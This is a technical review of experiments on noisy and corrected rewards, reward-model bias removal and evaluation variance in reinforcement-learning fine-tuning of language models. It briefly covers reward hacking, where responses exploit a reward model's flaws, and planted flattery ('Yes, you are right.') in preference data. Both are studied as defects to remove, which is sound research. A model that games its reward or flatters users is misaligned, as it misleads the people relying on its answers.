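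They then used the reward models in PPO and tested the resulting policies on nine benchmarks, including school mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score rose from a baseline of 62.83 to 66.20 with DIR. It was 63.31 with Skywork, an existing open reward model, and 63.92 with the best rival method for removing length bias. For a second starting model, the average rose from 55.68 to 59.25 with DIR, compared with 57.85 for the best rival.

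More than three quarters of the 3.37-point gain on the first model comes from TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where accuracy rose from 32.64% to 55.86%. The average gain over the other eight benchmarks is 0.9 points, and accuracy on RACE, a reading test, fell by 4.5. PPO on 20,000 general prompts seems more likely to have changed how the model words or formats its answers than to have taught it so many facts. Skywork's reward model alone had already raised TriviaQA accuracy to 49.01%. The policies did write more concisely. On ArenaHard, a set of difficult user requests, DIR's responses averaged 679 tokens and the baseline's 754, and a model acting as judge preferred DIR's 54.3% of the time.

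The penalty also works inside DPO, where it raised the nine-benchmark average by 1.09 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 6.84 for the second model. On ArenaHard, the DPO policies with the penalty won 49.1% and 45.3% of direct comparisons against the base models they started from. This was better than ordinary DPO (44.1% and 38.6%) but still less than half.

None of these length experiments has a clean-label baseline, since nobody knows how raters without a length bias would have voted. The formatting experiment comes closer to having one. Li and colleagues took a preference dataset and added pairs in which a response with bold text or a list was falsely labelled as better than the same response without formatting. These made up about 2% of the training pairs. For comparison, they also trained a reward model without the biased pairs. The table shows how often each reward model preferred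 the formatted version (ideally 50%) and its average accuracy on four parts of RewardBench, another test for reward models.

| Reward model | Prefers bold | Prefers list | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.0 | 92.5 | 84.5 |
| Biased pairs removed | 49.0 | 52.5 | 78.4 |
| Format Decoupling, an earlier method | 50.5 | 53.0 | 85.7 |
| DIR | 51.2 | 52.0 | 88.7 |

DIR beat the run without biased pairs by about 10 points, but ordinary training on the biased data also beat that run, by 6 points, so the 10-point gap is weak evidence that DIR outperforms clean labels. Li and colleagues conclude that removing pairs weakens the reward signal. That would be surprising if only the planted pairs were removed, because they contain no true information about quality. An unusually low baseline is at least as likely an explanation, as with Llama-3.2-1B on GSM8K, and repeating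 the filtered run would test this. DIR's 4-point lead over ordinary training is a safer estimate of its benefit.

The flattery experiments inserted "Yes, you are right." into some responses and varied how often the preferred response contained it. When the preferred response contained the phrase in 70% of the affected pairs, DIR raised overall accuracy by 2.3 to 5.0 points, depending on how many pairs were affected. At exactly 50%, the phrase did not predict preference, so there was no planted bias to remove, but DIR still raised accuracy by 2.6 to 3.1 points. InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the reward model's representation without specifying any feature, also beat ordinary training in all nine settings. Some of the improvement therefore seems to come from constraining the reward model in general, and would probably appear on clean labels too.

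Other work on reward models has found similar results. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to resist reward hacking (high scores for responses that exploit its flaws). DPO policies trained with it scored 8.31 on the MT-Bench conversation test, compared with 7.27 with an ordinary reward model. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, 2025) added a regulariser to the ordinary loss and did not model label errors. With high-quality preference data, this method beat the best 8-billion-parameter reward models by more than 5% on complex preference prediction. When the reward model was used in reinforcement learning, the resulting policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 7% higher and its responses were 40% shorter.

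## Explanations for a corrected run beating a clean one

When rewards are flipped at random, the corrected reward is the clean reward plus noise that averages to zero. A corrected run therefore has the same average update as its baseline trained on clean rewards and differs only in this noise.

If a corrected run really scores higher than a clean one, the added variance may help, for example by regularising the policy or making it explore. It may also change the optimiser's step size, which would help if the clean baseline's steps were the wrong size. The baseline may also have scored low. Systematic errors also change the average reward, which may happen to help.

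A benefit of noise is easily mistaken for a benefit of correction. In Dr.GRPO with AdamW, an uncorrected run has almost the same ratio of noise to signal as a corrected one, so if noise helps, both should beat the clean run. In the Llama-3.2-1B experiments of El Mansouri and colleagues, only corrected runs did.

### Label noise and flat solutions

The best-developed theory of helpful noise comes from supervised learning. A large network can usually fit its training data perfectly with many different parameter settings. Some of these solutions are flat, meaning small changes to the parameters barely raise the training loss, and others are sharp. Many researchers expect flat solutions to do better on new data, and noise in the labels can steer training towards them.

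A simplified example shows how. Suppose the loss forms a valley with a floor at zero. Let u be the position along the floor, v the distance from it, and h(u) the steepness of the walls, so that the loss is ½ · h(u) · v². Without noise, the parameters settle at v = 0 and have no reason to move along the floor. Fresh noise in the labels keeps v fluctuating, with a variance of about λ/2, where

λ = learning rate × noise variance / batch size

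The slope along the floor is ½ · h′(u) · v², which now averages λ · h′(u) / 4. The parameters therefore drift towards where the valley walls are less steep, as if the loss contained an extra term λ · h(u) / 4.

Blanc and colleagues proved a local version of this in 2020. They showed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with label noise moves away from a perfect fit unless the flatness term is already stationary there, but their proof covers only a movement too small to affect the model's predictions. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result to larger movements, proving that with high probability training comes close to a stationary point of the loss plus the flatness term within a polynomial number of steps. Their main theorem assumes squared loss, a smooth model, new noise at every step and a starting point near a perfect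 fit. They also extend it to classification losses, SGD with momentum and other noise distributions.

Random flips meet one of these conditions because a new flip is drawn for each response, but a wrong answer key does not, because it repeats the same error on every pass and the model can learn to fit it.

The rest of the theorem is harder to carry over to a policy gradient. Noise in the reward affects the parameters through G, the change that would make the sampled response more probable. As the policy becomes certain of one response, G for that response shrinks towards zero, so most of the noise disappears just when the drift along the valley floor should begin. Some noise remains because a language model can word a right answer in many ways, but much of it only favours one wording over another.

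The optimiser is also different, since the extensions do not include Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size and so changes both the learning rate and the shape of the noise. Under plain SGD, multiplying the reward has the same effect as raising the learning rate, so the correction itself would regularise training by strengthening the flatness term by a factor of 1/c compared with an uncorrected run. AdamW mostly cancels this effect.

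The training was probably also too short for the effect to appear. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 320 responses per batch and the noise variance at ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, λ would be about 10⁻⁹ under plain SGD. The number of steps in the theorem grows faster than 1/λ, and El Mansouri and colleagues trained for only about 1,170 steps. Adam's effective learning rate is much larger than 10⁻⁶ when gradients are small, so this calculation doesn't rule out the effect, but nobody has shown that it could act in so few steps.

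If flatness explained the corrected run's advantage, that run should have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than the clean run, and its advantage should grow once the clean run has fitted the training problems. El Mansouri and colleagues publish neither measurement. Their results with planted flips are evidence against this explanation, since the uncorrected Llama runs fell below the clean run and no Qwen3-0.6B run beat its clean baseline.

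### Groups with identical rewards

Noise changes training most visibly on questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong. Suppose all five responses in a group are right. The clean rewards are then all 1, so every advantage is zero and the group affects the update only through the KL penalty. With ρ− = 0.2, the chance that the rewards remain identical is 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, the group produces a gradient that depends entirely on chance.

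If one reward flips in a group of five right responses, Dr.GRPO without correction gives that response an advantage of −0.8 and the others 0.2 each. With correction, these become −1.14 and 0.29. The policy becomes less likely to write one solution and more likely to write the other four, although all five are equally correct. At ρ+ = 0.1, a group of five wrong responses also produces a random gradient 41% of the time, usually by reinforcing a single wrong response.

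There is little reason to think these pushes preserve diversity by stopping the policy from settling on one solution. Suppose the policy uses two correct methods equally often. Clean rewards would leave that split unchanged, but any random push makes it less even, whichever method it favours. A change from 50–50 to 60–40, for example, lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.673. In a simple softmax model with two responses, small random updates lower the expected entropy when the more likely response has less than about 82% of the probability, and raise it slightly when it has more.

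The effect on unsolved questions is more promising. Clean rewards provide no signal for changing the policy there, while a random push might move it towards a response it would otherwise rarely have tried. But the pushes are no more likely to lead towards a right answer than away from one.

Wrong answer keys should reduce diversity more than random flips do. Over ten passes through the data, a wrong key can push the policy towards the same answer ten times, while ten independent random pushes of the same size typically move it only about √10, or 3.2, times as far as one push. Zhu and Kang found that entropy was 9% lower under wrong keys than in their clean run, but El Mansouri and colleagues report no entropy for their random flips, so the prediction cannot be tested by comparing the two studies. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards can also make a policy less varied when training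 clips its updates, but the main runs of El Mansouri and colleagues did not use clipping.

If exploration explains the Llama result, the corrected policy should solve more distinct questions than the clean one when given many attempts, and its entropy should stay higher. Both should also be true of the uncorrected policy, because its groups produce random gradients just as often.

### The size of the steps

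Adam's divisor offers a more mundane explanation. Suppose a parameter's gradient has an average of μ and a standard deviation of s across batches. Adam divides by roughly the square root of the average squared gradient, so its average step is about

learning rate × μ / √(μ² + s²)

Noise raises s without changing μ, so the average step shrinks. On a question that the policy solves half the time, correcting for flips at ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2 raises the variance of the reward from 0.25 to 0.505. If random variation dominates the gradient, s rises by a factor of about 1.42, and progress along the clean gradient falls by about 30%.

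Reward noise resembles a lower learning rate in that it shrinks the useful part of each step, which could help if the clean run's learning rate was too high. But a lower learning rate also shrinks the random part of each step, and noise doesn't. A noisy run therefore keeps most of its movement, but less of it goes in a useful direction.

There is some evidence that large steps hurt Llama-3.2-1B. In the 50-step ablation by El Mansouri and colleagues, clipping the updates raised the uncorrected score by about six points at the lightest noise level. The clean baseline had no clipping either, so smaller or better-controlled steps might have improved it too. But the uncorrected run scored 11 points lower than the corrected one, even though Adam's larger divisor should have helped both equally, since their progress along the clean gradient falls to the same 70%.

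The gradient cap of 1.0 might explain the difference between the two runs. Suppose two batches have uncorrected gradients of length 0.6 and 1.2. The cap reduces the second to 1.0, so it counts 1.67 times as much as the first. The correction lengthens the gradients to 0.86 and 1.71, and the cap again reduces the second to 1.0, so it counts only 1.17 times as much. A corrected run therefore limits the influence of unusually large gradients more tightly, and some of those may come from unlucky flips. This benefit would be accidental, and a lower cap would also provide it. El Mansouri and colleagues do not publish gradient lengths, so it is unclear how often the cap took effect.

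For a question solved 99% of the time, flips at the same two rates also reduce the coefficient of the penalty term in their improvement guarantee for GRPO, from 9.05 under clean rewards to 0.73. The expected gain's coefficient shrinks less, by a factor of about 5.8, so the penalty's coefficient falls from 90% of the gain's to 42%.

A smaller penalty in a guarantee means that the policy could safely move further in each update, but the experimenter would have to relax the constraint on its movement for training to benefit. El Mansouri and colleagues say they got no benefit from the flattening because they kept β fixed, and they leave noise-dependent schedules to future work.

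### Errors that steer the policy

The explanations so far concern noise that averages out. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead treats an error as a fixed difference between the true reward of a response and the reward used in training. It classifies errors by how they affect the growth of the true reward during training, and proves that some are harmful, some make almost no difference and some speed training up.

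Reward errors matter little on responses that the starting policy almost never writes. Errors that put a response's reward below the policy's initial average are also usually harmless, because the policy then moves away from that response, except when the response has the highest true reward and the policy ought to move towards it. Harmful errors include the familiar case of giving a bad response a very high reward. Giving a bad response only a middling reward can also do damage if the policy already writes it often.

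The beneficial errors involve mediocre responses, which are better than the policy's average but worse than the best. In the simplest version of the theory, the policy's preference for a response grows at a rate equal to the response's probability times its advantage. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.44, so the best response has the larger advantage, 1.44 compared with 1.24. But the preference for the mediocre response grows about 26 times as fast because the policy produces it 30 times as often.

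The policy then concentrates on the mediocre response. Once it writes almost nothing else, gradients become tiny and it can take a very long time to move on. If an error gives the mediocre response a reward of −1 instead, only the best response has a positive advantage, and the policy moves straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as p, the initial probability of the best response, approaches zero. They show that training takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the true reward and at most on the order of p^(−1) with the error. These powers are close, so the proof guarantees only a modest relative saving unless p is extremely small, though the actual saving may be larger.

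The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy in which learning about one response doesn't directly affect the others. Shang and colleagues also show that learning the mediocre response doesn't necessarily block progress if it shares features with the best one. Half-right mathematical solutions often share many features with right ones.

One test of the idea trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO. Each prompt contained two formatting or wording constraints, and a response counted as correct only if it satisfied both. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, while the stricter reward gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the stricter reward led it to learn both. When the constraints were similarly difficult, both rewards usually worked.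 In some further tests with one easier constraint, partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed, so the initial probabilities of satisfying each constraint do not alone determine the outcome.

This cannot explain the runs with planted flips. Their clean reward is 1 or 0, so no response is mediocre in the required sense. The analysis also uses exact gradients, which average out random flips and leave every right response with the same reward.

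A real reward model might reject responses that reach the right number through faulty reasoning, which an answer key would accept, and this could push the policy towards sounder methods. Three of El Mansouri and colleagues' corrected runs with the RLHFlow reward model scored above clean runs of the same models. However, two of those leads were under a point, and no one has examined which right answers RLHFlow rejected. If this explanation is right, the gain would also have little to do with the correction and would come from the reward model's judgement.

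*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason why a less accurate reward can work better. Researchers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks two responses correctly. A model that scores the better response 0.51 and the worse one 0.49 ranks them correctly but hardly separates them. The paper calls the spread of rewards over the policy's own responses the reward variance, and proves that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to this variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. As a result, a policy can improve more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model than with a very inaccurate one.

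In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, Razin and colleagues found that training on a substitute reward could beat training on the true reward if the substitute had a higher reward variance. This is the clearest evidence so far that a wrong reward can outperform the right one, and the advantage comes from faster optimisation. Shang and colleagues likewise scored their policies mainly on training prompts, to separate optimisation from generalisation, and found almost the same increases on test prompts. Neither advantage depends on a smaller gap between training and test performance.

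Reward variance, as Razin and colleagues use the term, measures how far apart a reward function places different responses, and it is distinct from the variance of gradient estimates. Random flips do not raise it. On a question that the policy solves half the time, clean rewards have a reward variance of 0.25. Flips at ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2 bring the average rewards of right and wrong responses closer together, so the reward variance falls to 0.1225. The correction restores it to 0.25. This helps to explain why a correction can beat no correction when the optimiser doesn't cancel the change of scale, but not why it would beat clean rewards.

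### Adding noise to clean rewards on purpose

The most direct way to test whether noise helps is to add it to clean rewards. These rewards need no correction, so any improvement comes from the noise. *ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) did this with language models. It added a small random number to each reward before GRPO standardised the rewards within each group, drawing the number either uniformly from −0.05 to 0.05 or from a normal distribution with the same variance. The table gives test accuracy. The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the text-based mathematics and its vision version for Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams.

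| Algorithm and test | Clean rewards | Normal noise added | Uniform noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, GSM8K | 89.07 | 90.76 | 90.46 |
| GRPO, MATH | 48.01 | 52.55 | 51.96 |
| GRPO, Geometry3K | 43.10 | 44.67 | 44.36 |
| DAPO, GSM8K | 87.52 | 89.34 | 88.57 |
| Dr.GRPO, GSM8K | 86.13 | 87.69 | 87.34 |
| REINFORCE++, GSM8K | 86.25 | 87.96 | 87.59 |

Both noisy runs beat the clean run in all six rows, and that agreement is better evidence than any single row. Wei and colleagues also report that 1,000 steps with noise gave better results than 9,000 steps without it, and that four other models improved on GSM8K. They give no error bars. With 1,319 test problems, a difference between two GSM8K scores near 90% has a standard error of about 1.2 points from the choice of problems alone, so none of the GSM8K gains is convincing by itself. The gain on MATH is larger, but they show that the clean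 run's accuracy on that test went up and down between checkpoints.

Noise this small hardly matters in a group with both right and wrong responses. But if all five responses are right, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the noise alone. Rewards of 1.02, 0.99, 1.03, 0.96 and 1.00 have a standard deviation of only 0.024, and GRPO turns them into advantages of 0.82, −0.41, 1.22, −1.63 and 0. The noise therefore causes a full-sized random update on every question that would otherwise have contributed nothing.

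One of Wei and colleagues' ablations fits this account. Adding noise to a reward model's continuous scores had no visible effect on speed or final accuracy. Continuous scores are almost never identical within a group, so noise wasn't needed to create differences between them. If noise generally helped by leading the policy to flatter solutions, it might have helped here too.

Other results fit this explanation badly. Dr.GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so noise of this size should produce only tiny advantages in a uniform group, but it gained 1.56 points, almost as much as GRPO's 1.69. Wei and colleagues also found that noise limited to 0.01 gave little improvement and that 0.05 worked best. Under the published GRPO formula, these two settings should be nearly equivalent, because standardising removes the scale of the noise in uniform groups and both amounts are negligible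 in mixed ones. Either the code differs from the formula, perhaps through a constant in the divisor, or part of the difference between these runs is due to chance.

Wei and colleagues base their own explanation on the theory of Razin and colleagues. They add the variance of the noise to the reward variance and conclude that the minimum training time falls. But the theory concerns differences between the rewards of different responses, and noise that doesn't depend on the response averages out of the objective. Wei and colleagues also prove that the noise leaves the average gradient unchanged. The theory assumes exact gradients, so under it, training would follow the same path with or without the noise. Even if the minimum training time did fall, that would not prove that training was faster.

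They suggest that noise improves generalisation, since the clean and noisy runs both reached high training rewards but the noisy runs did better on the test. This kind of comparison suits a claim about regularisation, but it needs both policies' accuracy on the training problems, measured after training.

Even if the benefit is real, a corrected run receives far more noise than the amount Wei and colleagues preferred, which has a variance of 0.0008. At ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, the correction adds an average variance of 0.255 on a question solved half the time, about 300 times as much. When Wei and colleagues raised the noise limit from 0.05 to 0.5, which gives a variance of 0.083, results got worse. The correction added about three times that variance to the Llama run.

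Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, used much more noise, but in simulated control tasks, where the idea has a longer history. *Perturbation-based exploration methods in deep reinforcement learning* (2020), for example, describes adding occasional random bonuses to the reward. Ma and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the rewards of two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC (soft actor-critic), and reduced it to zero during training. They tested nine tasks, including running, pushing objects and turning them in a robotic hand, with five random seeds each.

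With rewards that tracked progress continuously, the noisy version scored higher in all 18 comparisons. The smallest relative gain was 10%, for PPO on a task with an egg-shaped object (63.08 to 69.20). On a picking task, both ordinary algorithms scored 0.07, while their noisy versions scored 19.01 and 21.90. Differences were often larger when the robot earned a reward only for reaching the goal. For example, SAC's score on a pen-turning task rose from 0.03 to 44.41. Many of the published spreads are exactly 0.00, so they probably do not measure variation between training runs. Still, gains this large are unlikely to be chance.

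A simpler task shows how noise can help exploration. A car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill, where it earns its only reward, and is penalised for using its engine. With clean rewards, ordinary SAC settled on the poor solution of doing nothing, which avoids the penalty. With noisy rewards, it tried more positions, found the goal and then learned to reach it.

Ma and colleagues support this with theorems stating that reward noise makes an agent's paths more varied. They show that noise increases the spread of the values a network predicts, then infer that the policy's choices also vary more, which does not always follow. Raising the predicted value of every action in one situation by the same amount increases the spread but leaves the choice of action unchanged, and larger differences between actions can make a softmax policy more predictable. The experiments are therefore stronger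 evidence than the proofs.

The conditions also differ from a corrected language-model run. PPO and SAC learn a second network that predicts future reward, and an accidental bonus can influence its predictions for some time. SAC also stores each noisy reward and uses it repeatedly. In the GRPO methods, a flip affects one response in one group, and there is no value network to carry its effect into later updates. Ma and colleagues remove the noise as training proceeds, so the final policy learns from clean rewards, whereas the flips in a corrected run continue at the same rate to the end. They also expect their method to work less well when rewards are extremely rare or tasks extremely long.

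### A weak baseline

The control tasks show that noise can help a lot when the clean run has failed, but this makes it hard to tell how much of the gain is due to the noise and how much to a weak baseline. The baseline explored too little, and adding noise was one of several ways to fix that. On the picking task with continuous rewards, three existing exploration methods also scored between 22 and 25, and on several tasks at least one of them beat the noisy version.

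The language-model results have a similar weakness. Wei and colleagues' clean Dr.GRPO run scored 86.13% on GSM8K after 9,000 steps, only 1.2 points above the 84.91% they report for the untrained model. Noise more than doubled this improvement, but a better learning rate or an earlier checkpoint might have done the same. Noise also beat the two alternatives they tried, capping gradients and skipping uniform groups, but they don't report how widely they tuned either.

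For Llama-3.2-1B, a low baseline explains more of the evidence than any theory of helpful noise, because all the wins with this model are over the same clean run. However, a low baseline does not explain the large gap between corrected and uncorrected runs. The clean run could have scored low for several reasons, including an unlucky seed, steps that were too large, or too little exploration on difficult questions. In the last two cases, noise might really have helped, but better settings for the clean run could have produced the same gain without it.

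## Controls that tell a real gain from an artefact

Llama-3.2-1B scored 5.35 points higher with corrected rewards than with clean rewards, but this compares only one run of each. Larger advantages, noise in the rewards, or an unlucky or badly tuned baseline could each have produced the gap. With a real verifier, useful information in the verifier's errors could also produce one. A better experiment would vary these factors one at a time, repeat every run, and measure more than one test score.

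### Matched runs

That result used Dr.GRPO with ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2. On a question that the policy solves half the time, the corrected rewards have a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for clean rewards, so the advantages are larger too. A clean run with every advantage multiplied by 1.42 would have advantages of the same typical size but no noise. If it did as well as the corrected run, the lead should be credited to larger advantages rather than to the correction.

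The control for noise is a run trained on clean rewards plus zero-mean random noise with the same variance as the corrected reward (0.327 for a right response and 0.184 for a wrong one). With planted flips, this run should score about the same as the corrected run. The comparison is more informative with a real verifier. If the corrected run scored higher in that case, noise alone would not explain its lead, and the verifier's errors probably contained something useful.

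The noisy run must use the same algorithm as the corrected one. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues built a simple task with two options that are equally good on average. REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient, behaved as expected, but GRPO drifted towards whichever option the starting policy favoured. An effect of noise under GRPO may therefore be absent under its variant Dr.GRPO.

In Dr.GRPO, dividing an uncorrected run's advantages by 0.7 makes it equivalent to the corrected run, because subtracting the group mean removes the correction's other effects. Comparing the two runs is therefore a good test of the code. With the same seed and deterministic software, they should agree apart from rounding. If they don't, they differ in some unreported way, as the 50-step ablation by El Mansouri and colleagues already suggests. Their full runs of about 1,170 steps take 10 to 20 hours on one A100 graphics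 processor, so a 50-step run should take less than an hour.

A run with deliberately wrong rates tests whether the estimates matter. In Dr.GRPO, only the sum of the rates matters, so swapping ρ+ and ρ− changes nothing, but assuming c = 0.5 makes every advantage 1.4 times as large as it would be with the true rates. If the correction works for the reason given in its theory, accuracy should be highest near the true c. A peak elsewhere would suggest that the rates are acting as an ordinary tuning parameter.

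Cai and colleagues ran this control while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They flipped rewards at rates of ρ+ = 0.1 and ρ− = 0.2, then corrected them using assumed rates from 0 to 0.2 for ρ+ and from 0.1 to 0.3 for ρ−. Accuracy held up when the assumed rates were too low and fell when they were too high. They attribute the decline to the correction's smaller denominator, which amplifies the variance, but it amplifies the signal by the same factor. Their default implementation also subtracts the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group, which cancels ρ+ everywhere except in the denominator. In effect, they varied the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty. A run without flipped rewards, scaled by the same factors, would show whether the wrong rates contributed to the decline.

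Their forward correction was much less sensitive to a wrong ρ−, because ρ− only sets a constant baseline in that method. Changing it alters individual updates but not the average update. At ρ− = 0.2, a rewarded response gets a weight of 0.2 and an unrewarded one gets −0.8, regardless of the rest of the group. Eight unrewarded responses to one question therefore cause eight negative updates, while GRPO would make no update from that group. A fair comparison run with clean rewards would keep this baseline by using the correction's average weights over the flips, which are 0 for a right response and −0.7 for a wrong one.

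The uncorrected control also needs the same normalisation as the corrected run. Neither of Cai and colleagues' corrections divides by the group's standard deviation, because the division would cancel the correction, but their uncorrected GRPO run does. In one experiment, they made the verifier reject correct answers more often in some formats than in others. The uncorrected run averaged 17.6% on six mathematics tests, below the untrained model's 20.3%, while the run with corrected rewards reached 31.2%. By the algebra above, an uncorrected run without the division and with the same scale would be identical to that corrected run, so the whole 13.6-point difference must come from normalisation, scale or chance. The change is still useful, but the gain is weak evidence for the estimated error rates.

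The table shows what each explanation predicts for Dr.GRPO at the published settings. "Higher" and "level" are relative to the original clean run. The column on the verifier's errors applies only to real verifiers.

| Run | Larger advantages helped | Noise helped | The verifier's errors helped | The clean run was unlucky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, new seeds | Level | Level | Level | Higher |
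| Clean, advantages × 1.42 | Higher | Level | Level | Higher |
| Clean plus matched noise | Higher | Higher | Level | Higher |
| Uncorrected | Level or lower | Higher | Higher | Uncertain |
| Uncorrected, advantages ÷ 0.7 | Same as corrected | Same as corrected | Same as corrected | Same as corrected |
| Corrected, assuming c = 0.5 | Differs from corrected | Close to corrected | Close to corrected | Close to corrected |

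All runs should also leave out the problems set aside to estimate the error rates for the correction, so that every run trains on the same data.

### Equal tuning

Every run needs the same search over learning rate, KL weight and stopping point, scored on problems held back from training, to rule out a badly tuned baseline. If the correction accidentally changed the KL weight or step size, the search can find the same setting for the clean run. Any lead that remains would suggest that noise or the verifier's errors are the cause.

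Trying more settings for one method than for another favours the method with more attempts. Suppose ten settings are equally good and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the ten scores will on average be 3.1 points above the settings' true accuracy. If the corrected method gets ten attempts and the uncorrected method gets one, the corrected method will appear about 3 points better even if the two are equal. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds and reporting only the new runs removes this bias.

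Researchers should also use the held-back problems to choose the stopping point, then score that checkpoint once on the test set. Lv and colleagues reported peak test scores, so they in effect chose the stopping point on the test set.

### How many runs

Repeating each run with different seeds shows how much the final score depends on chance. For two groups of runs, the usual approximation for the number needed in each is

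runs per group = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (SD / difference)² = 15.7 · (SD / difference)²

SD is the standard deviation between runs. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the SD is 2 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 16 runs per group. At El Mansouri and colleagues' running times, those 32 runs would take 320 to 640 hours on one A100. With the SD of 4.4 points from the Greek reasoning study, each group would need 76 runs.

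Testing for larger differences takes far fewer runs. With an SD of 2 points, four runs per group would be enough to detect a real difference of 5.35 points, allowing for the uncertainty in an SD estimated from so few runs. These runs would take 80 to 160 hours in total. If the SD were 4.4 points, each group would need about 12 runs.

The choice of test problems adds uncertainty, which a paired comparison reduces. Suppose two policies give different results on 300 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, with the corrected policy right on 185 of them and the clean policy right on the other 115. The corrected policy then leads by 5.3 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is 1.8 points if the two scores are treated as independent, but 1.3 if only the problems where the policies differ are counted. Pairing does not reduce variation between training runs, so an analysis of repeated runs should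 resample both the runs and the problems to calculate its confidence interval.

### Several noise levels against one clean run

At the three noise levels where the corrected Llama runs beat the clean one, their average lead is 4.34 points. All three leads are measured against the same clean run. If the SD between runs were 2 points, the average lead would have a standard error of 2.31, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. With a separate clean run for each lead, the standard error would be 1.63 and the probability about 0.8%.

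Repeating the clean run would help more than adding noise levels, which can't bring the standard error below the clean run's own 2 points. A standard rule gives a baseline shared by k groups √k times as many runs as each group, or about 2.2 times as many for five noise levels. Naming one comparison in advance as the main test also helps, since the largest of many measured gains will usually overstate the real effect.

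### Variation in scoring

A finished policy's score also varies if it samples its answers at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, scored nine models 20 times each without further training. They put the standard deviation at 5 to 15 points, with the largest values on AIME 2024 (30 questions) and AMC 2023 (40). A later table in the paper gives smaller values, mostly between 2 and 7 points on AIME 2024 and below 2 on the 500 questions of MATH-500.

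They recommend scoring a model at least ten times on small tests. This reduces scoring noise but not the variation between training runs. Suppose the SD is 2 points from training and 5 points from a single AIME evaluation. The combined SD is then 5.4, and detecting a 2-point difference would take about 114 training runs per group. Averaging ten evaluations of each policy lowers the combined SD to 2.5 and the number of runs to about 26 per group.

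The computer used for evaluation can also affect the score. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same evaluation on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 8 points for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, changed scores by up to 15 points. They say that switching between two evaluation programs generally made a difference of 1 to 2 points, but one of the two models they compared scored 22.2% with one program and 17.7% with the other. Scoring the clean runs on one machine and the corrected runs on another could therefore be enough to create a lead.

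El Mansouri and colleagues sampled their test answers at a temperature of 0.5, so their scores contain some of this variation. They don't say how many answers they sampled per problem. They probably sampled more than one, because 866 right answers out of 1,319 would be 65.66% and 867 would be 65.73%, but the published clean score is 65.69%. They may have averaged several answers per problem or the scores of unequal batches. Publishing the individual answers would settle this and allow a paired comparison.

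### Measures beyond one test score

Supporting a claim of regularisation requires measuring each final policy's accuracy on both the training problems and the test problems, using clean rewards to score both. Testing the policies on other kinds of tasks would reveal any losses outside mathematics.

Pass@k helps distinguish solving new questions from answering familiar ones more reliably. A policy that improves from 50% to 90% on one question gains 40 points at pass@1 but only 0.4 at pass@8, because eight attempts at 50% almost always include a right answer. Cai and colleagues report both measures for runs with a real rule-based checker. Their forward correction used a second verifier to recheck some of the rejected answers. The table shows its average final lead over uncorrected rewards across six tests.

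| Model | Lead at pass@1 | Lead at pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.1 | −0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.0 | 1.3 |

The correction seems to have made the first and third models answer more reliably without widening the range of questions they could solve. The differences are small, though, and it is unclear how much the results vary between training runs, because Cai and colleagues refer to five random seeds but their table also gives a spread for the untrained models, which must come from repeated scoring.

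Hochlehnert and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepScaleR, a small model trained further with reinforcement learning. It gained 9.0 points at pass@1 and 0.2 at pass@10 on AIME 2024. They found no consistent loss of diversity across the models they checked, so this training does not necessarily lower pass@k.

### The untrained model's score

Three papers give very different MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4%, Cai and colleagues 52.0%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues 64.3%. A lower starting score makes the gain from training look larger.

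In quite a few of the cases that Chandak and colleagues examined, the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated untrained one. In *Spurious Rewards*, the model trained with the format reward finished at 63.2%, below the untrained model's properly evaluated score of 64.3%. Against the same baseline, the gain from random rewards would fall from 21.4 points to 6.5. These comparisons mix two evaluation set-ups, however, and the better set-up might have raised the trained models' scores too. A proper test would use the same prompts, sampling settings and answer parser to score the weights from before and after training. Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to publish the trained weights and individual outputs, which would make such a test possible.

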